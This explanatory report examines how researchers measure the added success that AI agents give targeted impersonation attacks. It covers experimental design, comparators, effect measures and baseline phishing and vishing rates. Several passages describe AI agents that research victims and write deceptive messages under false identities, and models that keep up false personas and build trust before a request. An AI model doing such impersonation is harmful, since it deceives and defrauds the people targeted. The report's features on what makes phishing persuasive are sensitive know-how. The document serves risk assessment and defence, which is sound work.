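# Measuring how much AI agents raise the success of targeted impersonation attacks

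## What is a targeted impersonation attack, and what can an AI agent do in one?

A targeted impersonation attack is a message or call in which someone poses as a person or organization the victim trusts, and uses facts about the victim to get a click, a password or money. These attacks predate AI and work without it. Language models, the AI systems that produce text, can now write such messages, and AI agents can do more of the work. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes agents as systems that create content and also "operate autonomously to accomplish complex tasks", adjusting their decisions as conditions change.

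It is hard to tell from crime statistics how much AI agents raise attackers' success. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), victims of internet crime reported losses of more than $20 billion in 2025, including about $3 billion from business email compromise, a fraud that depends heavily on impersonation. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau linked only about $30 million of that $3 billion to AI and cautioned that its AI figures may be too low. Victims who pay a false invoice seldom know whether AI wrote it. Even a complete count would not show how many of these victims a human fraudster would have deceived without AI.

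### Types of attack

Phishing is a deceptive message meant to make the recipient click, disclose something or pay. Official definitions tend to be narrower. The *phishing* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists several that focus on extracting information. Some require the sender to pose as a reputable person or business, while others require only deception by electronic means. Studies may therefore report a "phishing success rate" for different outcomes, with one counting disclosed passwords and another counting payments.

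Generic phishing sends every recipient the same message, while spear phishing uses facts about one recipient to tailor the message to that person. IEEE gives NIST's definition of spear phishing as any highly targeted phishing attack. In an invented example, Ruth Keller pays the suppliers of a small museum. A notice about full mailboxes sent to all forty staff is generic phishing. A request to Ruth that seems to come from the roofing firm and mentions the repairs to the museum's roof is spear phishing.

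Pretexting means using an invented identity and story, often in a conversation, to obtain information or get someone to act. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) separates the pretext, the story behind the message, from personalisation, the detail that ties the story to the target. In Ruth's case, the pretext is a new accountant at the roofing firm reporting a change of bank, and the personalisation is the firm's name and the date of the works. Phishing and pretexting overlap. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1566.004 Spearphishing Voice Mappings*, which links attack techniques to a shared vocabulary for recording incidents, notes that phishing usually contains some pretexting, though a fake login page is hardly an invented scenario.

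Voice phishing, or vishing, is phishing or pretexting by telephone. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists it twice. One entry, *Spearphishing Voice*, covers calls made to get into computer systems, and the other covers calls made to elicit information for later use. MITRE also records attacks that combine channels, in which a phishing message tells the recipient to ring a number.

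In business email compromise, the attacker poses as someone whose payment requests a company would normally honour, usually an executive or supplier, or takes over that person's email account. The term describes the setting and aim of an attack more than its technique, so one attack can fall into several categories. The approach to Ruth, for example, is spear phishing, pretexting and attempted business email compromise. Adding up the figures for these categories therefore counts some attacks more than once.

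### The stages of an attack

Researchers divide the process into different numbers of steps. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes five, from collecting targets to learning from the results. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) uses three to get from an email address to a finished email. Following an attack until the attacker gets the money takes six steps.

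**Choosing a target.** Without an agent, a fraudster with limited time has to guess who is worth attacking, and a bookkeeper such as Ruth is an obvious choice. An agent can search for everyone on a staff list and drop the people it finds nothing about. Czybik and colleagues found public information linked to the addresses of 4,010 of the 7,741 employees of a German university. They included the entire staff, while Heiding and colleagues used volunteers, and neither team asked a system to judge who would be most worth attacking.

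**Public-source research.** Researching the target used to be the slow part of an attack. Two members of Heiding's team needed about 23 minutes per person to compile profiles of four people by hand. The team's automated tool produced a correct and sufficient profile in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%, though its task was easier because participants had stated their affiliation and field when they signed up. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with human experts on 30 consenting computer scientists, starting from a name and an affiliation. The experts took 18 minutes per person and found about 15 facts, all correct. One version of the agent found 70 facts in five minutes, and another found 96 in 21 minutes; about 92 to 93% of the facts were correct in both. Academics leave unusually full public records, so an agent would probably find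 fewer facts about someone like Ruth.

**Choosing an identity and a story.** A human attacker considers whom the target would expect to hear from. In the university study, a model chose the sender from a set of identities the researchers had prepared, then chose the email's topic. Francia and colleagues left the sender's role entirely to the model. Their participants said that details matching their job and routines made a message more credible, while wrong or vague details made them suspicious, so an agent that names the wrong roofing firm may do worse with Ruth than one that names no firm.

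**First contact.** Heiding's team took another ten minutes to write each email by hand. Their tool wrote and sent emails without anyone reading them first. Czybik and colleagues read every email before it was sent, to protect the recipients, and removed four.

**Follow-up.** Ruth may write back to ask why the account has changed. Someone then has to answer in character, and a person can keep up only a few such exchanges at a time. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes models that hold a false identity throughout a conversation, build trust before making a request, and change their approach after a refusal. The targets were AI assistants, so the paper shows that models can behave this way but not how people would respond.

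After a target responds, the attacker still has to turn the response into access or money, by using a stolen password or moving a payment on before the bank can recall it. Agents now do some of this work, which people used to do by hand. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate intrusions across several platforms. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers an FBI warning about similar attacks on public bodies and critical infrastructure.

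It is less clear how much of an attack AI agents can carry out without people. The International AI Safety Report of early 2026 judged that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. By November, GAO listed agents that complete multiple stages "with minimal human input" as an emerging trend. The later assessment deserves more weight because the technology is changing quickly, but completing multiple stages falls short of completing a whole attack, and both assessments concern cyberattacks in general. Phishing experiments provide little evidence about what happens after a victim clicks. Czybik and colleagues measured only as far as the click. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to revenue, and used conversion rates from legitimate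 marketing in their economic calculations.

### Three uses of AI that studies often mix

A claim about "AI phishing" can refer to any of three quite different divisions of labour.

In the oldest version, a model writes one message for everybody. Bethany and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, compared model-written and human-written emails on the same topics within a large educational organisation. Czybik and colleagues reviewed this and four other studies and note that all five relied on fixed templates. Such a comparison tests only the wording. If the model's notice about full mailboxes does better, it is because the notice is better written, since it contains nothing about the individual recipient.

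A model can also tailor messages using facts that someone else supplies. Francia and colleagues asked 180 working adults in the United States for their job title, their responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a shared project, and had a model write simulated phishing emails using increasing amounts of this information. The participants thus supplied details that an attacker would normally have to research, and did so more accurately than an outsider could. They also knew that the emails were simulated, and they reported what they would do rather than responding to real emails in a busy inbox. The study can help show which details persuade people, but not whether an agent would have found those details.

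The third use is to have AI run the research and contact from end to end. Heiding and colleagues call a campaign "fully automated" when models gather the information, write the emails, send them and adapt, with no human intervention. From here on, a "research-then-impersonate agent" means an AI system that researches a target and then writes or speaks to that target under a false identity, with no human steps in between. Existing experiments fall slightly short of this. People wrote the standing instructions for Heiding's tool, and people checked the emails in the university study. Both systems sent a single email and did not hold a conversation, so their results cover the attack on Ruth only up to her first click, not her questions or the payment.

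### How to read an experiment

GAO and the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) both found that there is no widely accepted way to evaluate AI's offensive abilities. Most of what researchers know about impersonation comes from controlled experiments, a general-purpose method.

Heiding and colleagues randomly assigned 101 volunteers to four groups, or arms, and compared how they behaved. The first arm received a lightly adapted spam email, the second received emails written by human experts, the third received emails that AI had researched and written alone, and the fourth received emails for which the researchers could correct the AI's work before sending. Because assignment was random, the people in each arm differed only by luck, so any gap in behaviour too large to be luck must come from the emails.

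Researchers cannot always assign every participant at random. Spear phishing requires information about the target, so people with no public trace cannot be sent it, and they may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as rarely reading their email. Czybik and colleagues therefore sent generic messages to 600 people who did have public information, so that they could be compared with similar people who received spear phishing.

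The baseline rate is the share of targets who fall for an attack made without AI. The comparator is the condition that a study compares its AI attacks with, and "a human attacker" can mean different things across studies. In the university study, it was a senior researcher with seven minutes per target. In Heiding's study, it was a set of expert emails broad enough to suit many fields of research. Rates also need a stated denominator. In the university study, 65 people clicked on the generic model-written email, which is 3.0% of the 2,165 messages sent and 3.7% of the 1,735 delivered.

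Chance also affects the measured click rate. In Heiding's fully automated arm, 14 of 26 recipients (54%) clicked, but another 26 people from the same population might have produced 11 clicks, or 17. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true values reasonably compatible with the measured result. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For 14 clicks out of 26, the Wilson method, which Heiding and colleagues use, gives a range from about 35% to 71%. Larger arms give narrower intervals. With more than 3,000 recipients, as in the university's AI spear phishing arm, the interval extends only about one percentage point either side of the measured rate.

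### Why a high success rate is not yet an added effect

Suppose an agent persuades Ruth to change the roofing firm's bank details. If a human fraudster could have persuaded her in half an hour, AI has not raised the chance of success, though it may have made the attempt much cheaper. The added effect is the difference between the success rates with and without AI, so measuring it requires both rates.

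In Heiding's study, the apparent benefit of AI depends heavily on the comparison group. Fully automated AI emails drew clicks from 54% of recipients, more than four times the 12% for adapted spam, but the spam was barely personalised, so that gap mixes the effect of AI with the effect of knowing something about the recipient. Emails from human experts, who tailored them to some extent, also reached 54%. Equal rates in groups this small do not prove that AI made no difference. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from 14 clicks out of 26 and 13 out of 24, runs from about 26 percentage points in the experts' favour to about 26 in the AI's.

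## What exactly should be estimated?

How much AI adds to an attack's success depends on the alternative it is compared with, as the two comparisons in Heiding and colleagues' experiment showed. It also depends on the attacker, the targets and the outcome measured. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a template sentence for reporting such effects, with blanks for the population, the AI condition, the outcome and the counterfactual (what would have happened otherwise).

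### With the agent and without it

Ruth Keller, the museum bookkeeper, would either fall for an agent's message or resist it. She would also either fall for or resist whatever the same attacker would have sent without the agent. Statisticians call these two results her potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defined the effect of a treatment on one person as the difference between them. If 1 means falling for the attack and 0 means resisting it, then:

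effect on Ruth = Y(with agent) − Y(without agent)

The effect on a target is 1 if only the agent's attack would have fooled them, −1 if only the unaided attack would have, and 0 if both or neither would have. The added effect is the average of these values over a population. It equals the success rate if everyone received the agent's attack minus the success rate if everyone received the unaided one.

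Nobody can observe both outcomes for Ruth, a difficulty that Holland named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example of a light switch, most people would accept comparing "on" with "off" by flicking it, because they trust the room to stay the same in between. But one odd request from the roofing firm would make Ruth more suspicious of the next, so sending her both attacks in turn would not show how she responds to each alone.

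Researchers get round this by using random assignment to estimate the average effect, leaving Ruth's own effect unknown. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of someone who tosses a coin as each pedestrian approaches, then looks up at the sky on heads and straight ahead on tails. If, over thousands of tosses, 55% of pedestrians look up after heads and 1% after tails, the person's looking up must have caused the difference, because the coin alone decided which group each pedestrian was in. Likewise, in a phishing experiment, the targets who receive the unaided attack show how often those who receive the AI-aided attack would have fallen for the unaided one.

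Crime records can mislead badly because attacks with and without AI agents aren't randomly assigned to targets. If criminals use agents only against wary, well-defended targets and send crude spam to everyone else, the agents may have a lower success rate than the spam, even though they would do better against any given person.

Random assignment also needs well-defined treatments. "The effect of AI relative to an expert" is ambiguous because an expert with five minutes is a different comparison from an expert with five days. One person's treatment should not affect another person's outcome either. If one of Ruth's colleagues receives the unaided attack and warns the office, Ruth's response no longer depends only on the message she received. Researchers can limit this problem by assigning everyone in an office to the same arm.

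When a study assigns targets at random, the researchers still choose the attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) randomised the attackers instead, giving half of its 157 participants AI tools for a set of hacking challenges while the rest worked without AI. Such a trial measures the effect of access to AI on people of a certain skill level, including those who use it badly. An agent that researches a target and then carries out the impersonation leaves its user little to do, so randomising targets can show most of what matters about its success rate. It cannot show how many people would take up phishing because the agent exists.

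AI researchers often call the added effect "uplift", but they use the word inconsistently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a RAND paper uses it for any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI safety institute uses it for the help that AI gives bad actors, and OpenAI uses it for changes between versions of a model. The word also implies improvement, but the added effect can be zero or negative.

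### Compared with what?

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of this kind. One said that people in a control group always have some technology available, so the effect of AI is "always relative to something". For impersonation attacks, there are at least five plausible comparators.

A generic message is the right baseline if the attacker would otherwise have sent bulk spam. The difference in success rates measures how much such an attacker gains by switching to an agent, but doesn't identify the cause of the gain. Heiding's comparison with adapted spam is an example.

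To find out whether AI is more persuasive than a person, researchers would have to give a human expert the same facts and the same amount of time as the AI. Any difference would then come from the choice of story and the writing. By design, this comparison excludes the agent's speed at finding facts, which may be its main advantage.

A human expert with unlimited time is a stricter comparator. It tests whether an agent matches the best that people can do, which matters for the few targets, such as a finance director, on whom attackers already spend days. Finding no added effect here would not mean that agents add no risk for Ruth. Hardly anyone would spend days on a museum bookkeeper, so without an agent she would probably face a hasty email or no attack at all. Neither Heiding's team nor Czybik's used this comparator.

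To measure whether AI enables people who could not otherwise mount an attack, studies should compare novices who have AI with novices who have only a search engine. On the easiest of the three attack chains in Aguirre and colleagues' trial, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically skilled participants. Most of the trial's estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. The tasks were also technical intrusions, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the result is at most weak evidence that novices gain more. Their gain probably also depends on practice. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected a person who had never used generative AI to benefit little at first and perhaps much more six months later.

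This comparator is becoming harder to set up. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, notes that search engines increasingly include AI and that control participants can consult a chatbot outside the test. In both cases the control group gets some of the treatment, which tends to shrink the measured gap. Some evaluators therefore define the comparator as the online resources available in 2023. That gives a cleaner measure of what AI has added in total, but no attacker now faces those conditions.

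The last comparator, an attacker with last year's model, shows what a new model adds to the tools attackers already have. A company deciding whether to release the model has good reason to measure this. But Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) warn in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that increases small enough to accept one at a time can accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker succeeds with 10% of targets without AI and that each of five yearly models adds 3 percentage points. Each increase looks small, but by the fifth model the success rate is 25%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that AI developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the models already available, and recommends that they state which comparison they use.

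The developers' own danger thresholds also imply different comparators. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects these thresholds. Amazon's covers help beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. One of Meta's thresholds covers fraud that AI carries out from start to finish for much less than black-market services cost. Magic, a smaller developer, includes in its thresholds a tenfold fall in an expert's cost for certain attacks. An agent that wrote no better than a hired fraudster but cost almost nothing could cross Meta's threshold without raising the success rate per target.

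Whichever comparator researchers choose, they have to test both attacks against the same defences, because even a persuasive email adds no victims if it never reaches an inbox. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) reviewed Hazell's 2023 paper on spear phishing with language models and found that it did not analyse how the models would help attackers get past the protections already built into email services and operating systems.

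### Differences, ratios and odds

Researchers can express the difference between the success rate with the agent, p₁, and the rate without it, p₀, in several ways. The risk difference is p₁ − p₀. The risk ratio is p₁ / p₀. The odds ratio is [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)], where odds are successes per failure. The table applies all three to two invented cases.

| | Success rises from 1% to 3% | Success rises from 20% to 60% |
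|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 2 percentage points | 40 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | 3 | 3 |
| Odds ratio | 3.06 | 6 |
| Attacks per extra victim | 50 | 2.5 |

The claim that AI "triples" the success of phishing would be true of both columns, but it means 2 extra victims per 100 targets in one and 40 in the other. The bottom row is 1 divided by the risk difference, which is equivalent to the "number needed to harm" in medical research.

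*Causal Inference* recommends choosing the measure to suit the purpose. The risk difference is the right measure for counting victims. Unlike the risk ratio, it is also the average of the effects on individual people. The risk ratio shows how much better one method is than another, but it should be reported with the baseline rate. It is also limited by that rate, since no success rate can exceed 100%. For example, no method could triple the 54% that Heiding's human experts achieved.

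The odds ratio is the easiest to misread. Researchers often report it because logistic regression, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes, produces it directly. It nearly equals the risk ratio when success is rare, as in the first column, but can be far larger when success is common. In Heiding's experiment, the click rate was 42 percentage points higher for the AI emails than for adapted spam, with a risk ratio of 4.5 and an odds ratio of about 8.6. Reading that odds ratio as "8.6 times as likely to click" would overstate the risk ratio by a factor of nearly two.

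### Per target, per hour and per campaign

All these measures concern success per target. An attacker may care more about successes per hour of work or per dollar spent, and the public may care more about the total number of victims. The expected total is N × p, where N is the number of attempts and p is the success rate. An agent that lowers p can still raise the total if it increases N by a larger factor.

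Take an attacker with 40 hours to spend. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's time per target | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Targets reached in 40 hours | 80 | 800 |
| Success per target | 10% | 4% |
| Expected successes | 8 | 32 |
| Successes per hour | 0.2 | 0.8 |

An experiment that compared success rates per target would show that AI lowered the rate by 6 percentage points. The attacker would still have four times as many victims with AI, and would break even at a success rate of only 1%.

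An agent can raise successes per hour without raising total successes. If only 200 people were worth attacking, the agent would reach them all in ten hours and deceive 8, the same number as 40 hours of work by hand. Setting up the agent also takes time. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the paper on the same experiment by Heiding's team, put the development time of an AI phishing system at roughly 260 hours. With that included, the invented attacker would need to run the agent for almost 90 hours before it beat working by hand on successes per hour.

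*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) makes the same separation in its models of nine kinds of cyberattack. "Efficacy uplift" is the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it. "Volume uplift" is the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it. The number of attacks is calculated as the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes. Multiplying the two uplifts gives the ratio of total successes. In the table above, efficacy uplift is 0.4 and volume uplift is 10, so successes rise fourfold.

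Counting attackers matters because a cheap, easy tool may draw in people who would never otherwise have tried phishing, and an experiment with a fixed set of attackers would miss them. Of the nine scenarios, phishing by amateurs showed the largest rise in total risk from late-2025 AI. That result rests on estimates from a language model playing various security experts, and Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative.

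### When one success is enough

Someone collecting fraudulent payments wants as many victims as possible, but an intruder trying to get into a company's network may need only one password. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At a success rate of 2%, 100 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success.

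The expected number of successes, N × p, is correct even when attempts affect one another, provided p is the average success rate across all of them, but the formula for the chance of at least one success is not. If an email filter blocks an entire campaign four times out of five, and 10% of recipients fall for it when it gets through, the average success rate is 2%, and 100 messages produce two victims on average. The chance of at least one victim is about 20%, because the filter blocks or passes all the messages together.

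Warnings also break the assumption of independence. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) presents a model in which each message has a 3% chance of a click, a 1.5% chance that a person raises the alarm and a 1% chance that software does. The intruder needs at least one click and no alarm. The chance of success peaks at 28% with 26 messages and then declines, because the added risk of an alarm outweighs the added chance of a click. A calculation that ignored alarms would give 55% for 26 messages. For 100 messages it would give 95%, while the model's assumptions imply less than 8%.

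The same model suggests that an intruder has less use for volume than a fraudster does. In one scenario, AI writes bulk phishing as effectively as people write spear phishing, which the model represents as a 30% click rate and fewer alarms raised by people. The chance of an undetected intrusion then peaks at 84% after nine messages, which a person could write by hand. The rates are assumed, not measured, but they show why an intruder may care most about success per target even if a fraudster cares most about total successes.

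### Whom the average leaves out

An average can hide effects that cancel out. *Causal Inference* gives an invented population of 20 people, ten of whom would die if everyone were treated and ten if no one were. The average effect is zero, yet the treatment kills six people who would have lived and saves six who would have died. Similarly, an agent might fool Ruth with a request about the roof but fail with a curator who would have fallen for the notice about full mailboxes. The average effect across the two is zero, but the attacker can now fool the person who can make payments.

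An experiment cannot identify the individuals whom only the agent would fool, because nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the agent. But it can estimate separate effects for groups, such as finance staff and everyone else. Suppose an agent raises the attack success rate by 30 percentage points among a company's 100 finance staff and does not change it among the other 900 employees. A study of the whole company would find an average increase of 3 points, although a fraudster who targeted only the finance staff would gain 30.

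Real attackers choose their targets, and an agent may change whom they choose. Suppose the 80 people attacked by hand in the earlier example are among the 800 whom the agent reaches. For those 80, the agent lowers the chance of being deceived from 10% to 4%, which means about 5 fewer victims. Nobody would have contacted the other 720 without the agent, so their chance rises from zero to 4%, which means about 29 more victims. Nearly all the harm falls on these 720 people, and the right comparison for them is no attack, not a human expert or a generic email.

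Murray and colleagues use the term "target uplift" for a related shift, in which AI may let attackers who used to pursue small victims go after larger, richer and better-defended ones. They offer no simple equation for it and found no clear sign of it in their ransomware scenarios. An experiment with a preset list of targets cannot detect either change. To measure both changes, researchers would have to let attackers with and without the agent pick their own targets, then compare the number of victims in the whole population, including people neither group contacted.

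## How often do people fall for these attacks when no AI is involved?

Measured success rates for attacks made without AI run from about 1% to more than 70%. The rates vary with the messages, the people who received them and how researchers counted successes.

### Email experiments

One of the highest rates comes from one of the earliest experiments, a harmless attack on Indiana University students described in *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005). The researchers collected information about friendships from social networking sites and sent 487 students an email that seemed to come from a friend. Another 94 received the same message from an invented stranger with a university address. A link in the email led to a page asking for the student's university password, which the researchers checked against the university's login system without storing it. In the friend group,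 349 of the 487 students (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 of the 94 (16%) in the stranger group.

The 95% confidence intervals, 68 to 76% and 9 to 23%, are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Only the sender changed, so the 56-point difference is a fairly direct measure of how much a friend's name raised the success rate. The 72% is harder to generalize because the researchers chose students aged 18 to 24 partly for how much they had disclosed online. They wanted typical phishing victims rather than typical students. The 16% may also be high for a message from a stranger, since the university address probably made the sender more credible.

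Studies of whole workforces find lower rates. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. Each received eight simulated phishing emails, tailored to the organisation but not to individuals. Employees clicked on 5.7% of the emails. On 4.1% they went further and did something dangerous, such as submitting a password or enabling macros (small programs that can be embedded in a document).

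That 5.7% understates how often people clicked when they saw no warning. The company displayed a warning above each simulated email for two thirds of the participants. The remaining third made 3,964 of the 6,680 clicks. They clicked on about 10% of the emails they received, compared with roughly 3.5% for those who saw warnings. The 10% rate is the better baseline for an attack that arrives looking like ordinary mail.

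Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a similar trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. In each of eight months in 2023, its 19,789 employees received one of ten simulated emails. The click rate was about 12.7% across all the emails, ranging from 1.8% for one about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. The hospital had set its mail system to let the simulations through, and the analysis left out staff who never logged in. A real campaign would lose some messages to filters and abandoned accounts, so these rates apply only to messages that reach people who use their email.

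Averages over many studies disagree just as much. In *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, Sommestad and Karlzén combined 48 papers and found a mean rate of 21%, which mixes clicks, passwords and opened attachments. They also cite Cofense, a company that sells phishing simulations, where 12% of 135 million emails in 2017 and 2018 led employees to do something risky. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a median click rate of 1.4% for 8,395 simulated email campaigns.

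The gap between 21% and 1.4% does not show that people have become fifteen times more careful. Verizon's figure is a median, and a minority of very successful campaigns would raise a mean but barely affect a median. Companies also choose their own simulations, and many may choose easy ones. All ten emails in the hospital trial had a higher success rate than Verizon's median.

| Attack | What counted as success | Rate per message | People caught at least once |
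|---|---|---|---|
| Students, email from a "friend" | Valid password | 72% | 72% (one email) |
| Students, email from a stranger | Valid password | 16% | 16% (one email) |
| Company staff | Click | 5.7% | 32% (eight emails) |
| Hospital staff | Click | 12.7% | 56% (eight emails) |
| 48 papers combined | Varies | 21% (mean) | – |
| 8,395 commercial campaigns | Click | 1.4% (median) | – |

### Phone calls and requests in person

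Researchers have run far fewer experiments by telephone. In the most systematic one, Tu, Doupé and colleagues placed automated calls to 3,000 work numbers at Arizona State University over one working week (*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, 2019). The numbers were randomly divided into ten groups of 300. A recorded message described a problem or a reward and asked the recipient to press 1. A second message asked for the last four digits of the recipient's Social Security number, which criminals can use for identity fraud. To protect recipients, the system recorded only whether they entered any digits, so someone who entered made-up digits counted as a victim.

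The standard call showed a Washington, DC number and used a synthetic male voice with an American accent. The caller claimed to be from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, and threatened a lawsuit. The other nine versions changed one or more of these features:

| Feature | Versions compared |
|---|---|
| Area code | Washington, toll-free, local |
| Name on the phone's display | None, "W-2 Administration" |
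| Voice | Synthetic, recorded human |
| Gender of the voice | Male, female |
| Accent | American, Indian |
| Claimed organisation | IRS, a university pay office |
| Motive | Fear (lawsuit, withheld pay), reward (tax refund, bonus) |

Tu and colleagues single out the false caller ID as having a significant effect. In that version, the recipient's phone displayed the name "W-2 Administration", after the form on which US employers report wages. As in the student experiment, the attack was more successful when it appeared to come from a familiar source.

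The experiment is less informative about smaller effects. If about 5% of the people in each of two groups of 300 gave their digits, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 3.5 percentage points either side, so the trial could easily miss a feature that added two points. The comparison between organisations also changed the story, from a lawsuit to withheld pay, which makes it hard to attribute any difference to the organisation alone. The university's real human resources department objected to the use of its name, so the researchers had to invent an office, whereas a criminal could have used the real name.

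According to ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019), most people who received the tax calls and completed the survey afterwards said they already knew that the IRS does not make such calls. Some said a foreign accent had added to their suspicion. These respondents stayed on the line to answer questions, and they may have been more alert than those who hung up.

Unlike a recording, a live caller can answer questions and calm a doubtful listener. In an experiment published in 2016 by Jan-Willem Bullée, Marianne Junger and colleagues in the Netherlands, callers told employees that their computers were sending out spam and asked them to download and run a program to fix it. A little under half of those who had not been warned beforehand did so. The experiment involved only a few dozen people, so the true rate could be well above or below that. It still suggests that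 a conversation can persuade many people to do something much riskier than clicking a link.

In a study published in 2017, Junger and colleagues also asked passers-by in a shopping street to fill in a questionnaire, and 79% gave their email address and 44% gave nine digits of their bank account number. These rates are high, but the request was of a different kind. It was made in person, and nobody had to believe a false story about a tax debt or a broken computer. Part of an account number is also much less useful to a thief than a password.

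There is little commercial data on phone attacks. Verizon reports a median click rate of close to 2% for simulated attacks by phone, about 40% higher than for email. That median combines text messages with voice calls and comes from only 35 campaigns, a sample Verizon warns is small. It is weak evidence that phone attacks work better than email, and it cannot serve as a baseline for voice phishing alone.

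### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the range comes from differences between the messages. In the hospital trial, employees of the same organisation were 17 times as likely to click on the most successful email as on the least successful. Rates differed even between emails on similar topics, with 7.6% of recipients clicking on one about enrolling for benefits, a quarter of the rate for the one about vacation policy. Sommestad and Karlzén cite a study with an even wider gap, in which 0.3% of targets fell for a credit card scam and 37% fell for one about course registration.

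NIST's Phish Scale, published in 2020, is an attempt to rate how hard a phishing email is to detect. A rater first counts the cues that could reveal that the email is fake, such as spelling mistakes or a sender's address that doesn't match the name, and then scores "premise alignment", which is how well the story fits the recipients' work. This score is higher if the email imitates a normal workplace process, concerns the recipients' duties, matches current events or makes people worry about ignoring it, and lower if staff have recently had training or warnings about that kind of message. Emails with few cues and a close fit are the hardest to detect.

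On this scale, difficulty depends on the recipient as well as the wording. The request to change the roofing firm's bank details fits Ruth Keller's job closely, but it would make little sense to a curator who never pays suppliers. An email can also fit its recipient by chance. Sommestad and Karlzén describe a test in which recipients found an email about a missed call more believable if they really had missed one.

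The scale can help researchers check that the emails in two arms are about equally hard to detect. But it sorts emails into broad levels and does not predict click rates, so researchers cannot use it to convert a baseline for an easy email into one for a hard email.

The claimed sender can matter as much as the story, even when the sender isn't a friend. Jagatic and colleagues mention an exercise at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades in an email from a fictitious colonel. The attackers needed to know only that cadets obey colonels and worry about grades. An AI agent that spent 20 minutes researching each cadet would have little room to raise that success rate.

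Rates also depend on what the attacker requests. Clicking a link takes less trust than typing a password, and about 27% of the clicks in the company study were not followed by a more dangerous action. That figure is approximate because the company could not detect people who opened an attachment without enabling macros, and it did not check whether submitted passwords were real. Jagatic and colleagues did check, so their 72% includes only people who entered real passwords. *Real-World Phishing Experiments*, by Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, describes another early experiment, which estimated that about 11% of an auction site's users would give up their login details.

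Repeated attempts catch more people. In the hospital trial, 9.7% of employees had clicked on a simulated email after one month, and 56% had done so at least once after eight months. In the company study, the rate was 5.7% per email but 32% per person. The rate per message is relevant to an attacker who sends one email to each employee, and the rate per person to a security officer who wants to know how many staff will eventually click. Comparing one study's rate per message with another's rate per person can make the results appear to differ fivefold even if employees in both behaved the same way.

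The rate per message is not enough to calculate the rate per person. If every hospital employee had the same independent 12.7% chance of clicking each time, about 66% would have clicked at least once in eight months. The actual figure was ten points lower because some people clicked repeatedly and others rarely did.

Success rates also vary with timing. In the student experiment, 70% of successful logins came in the first 12 hours, so a study that stopped counting after an hour would have reported a much lower rate. Rates also vary by season. Cofense's success rate with an email about an online order rose from 4.4% in the first quarter of 2018 to 18.4% in the second. People also ignore many legitimate emails. In one experiment that Sommestad and Karlzén reviewed, only 40% of recipients clicked the link in a legitimate message. A phishing email that drew clicks from 20% of the same people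 would have been half as effective as the legitimate one.

### Are some people reliably easier to fool?

There is only weak evidence that older people, women or people with poor computer skills are more vulnerable, although security advice often singles them out. Of the 140 statistical tests that Sommestad and Karlzén collected, 116 concerned characteristics of the recipient, and most of those showed no significant relationship. Many of the studies had problems with sampling or control, so they may have missed some real differences.

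The company study was large enough to detect modest differences between age groups. Employees aged 18 and 19 clicked more than any other age group. Those aged 50 to 59 did worse than both those in their twenties and those over 60, so results did not simply worsen with age. People over 60 who still work may also differ from retired people of the same age, whom a workplace study does not include.

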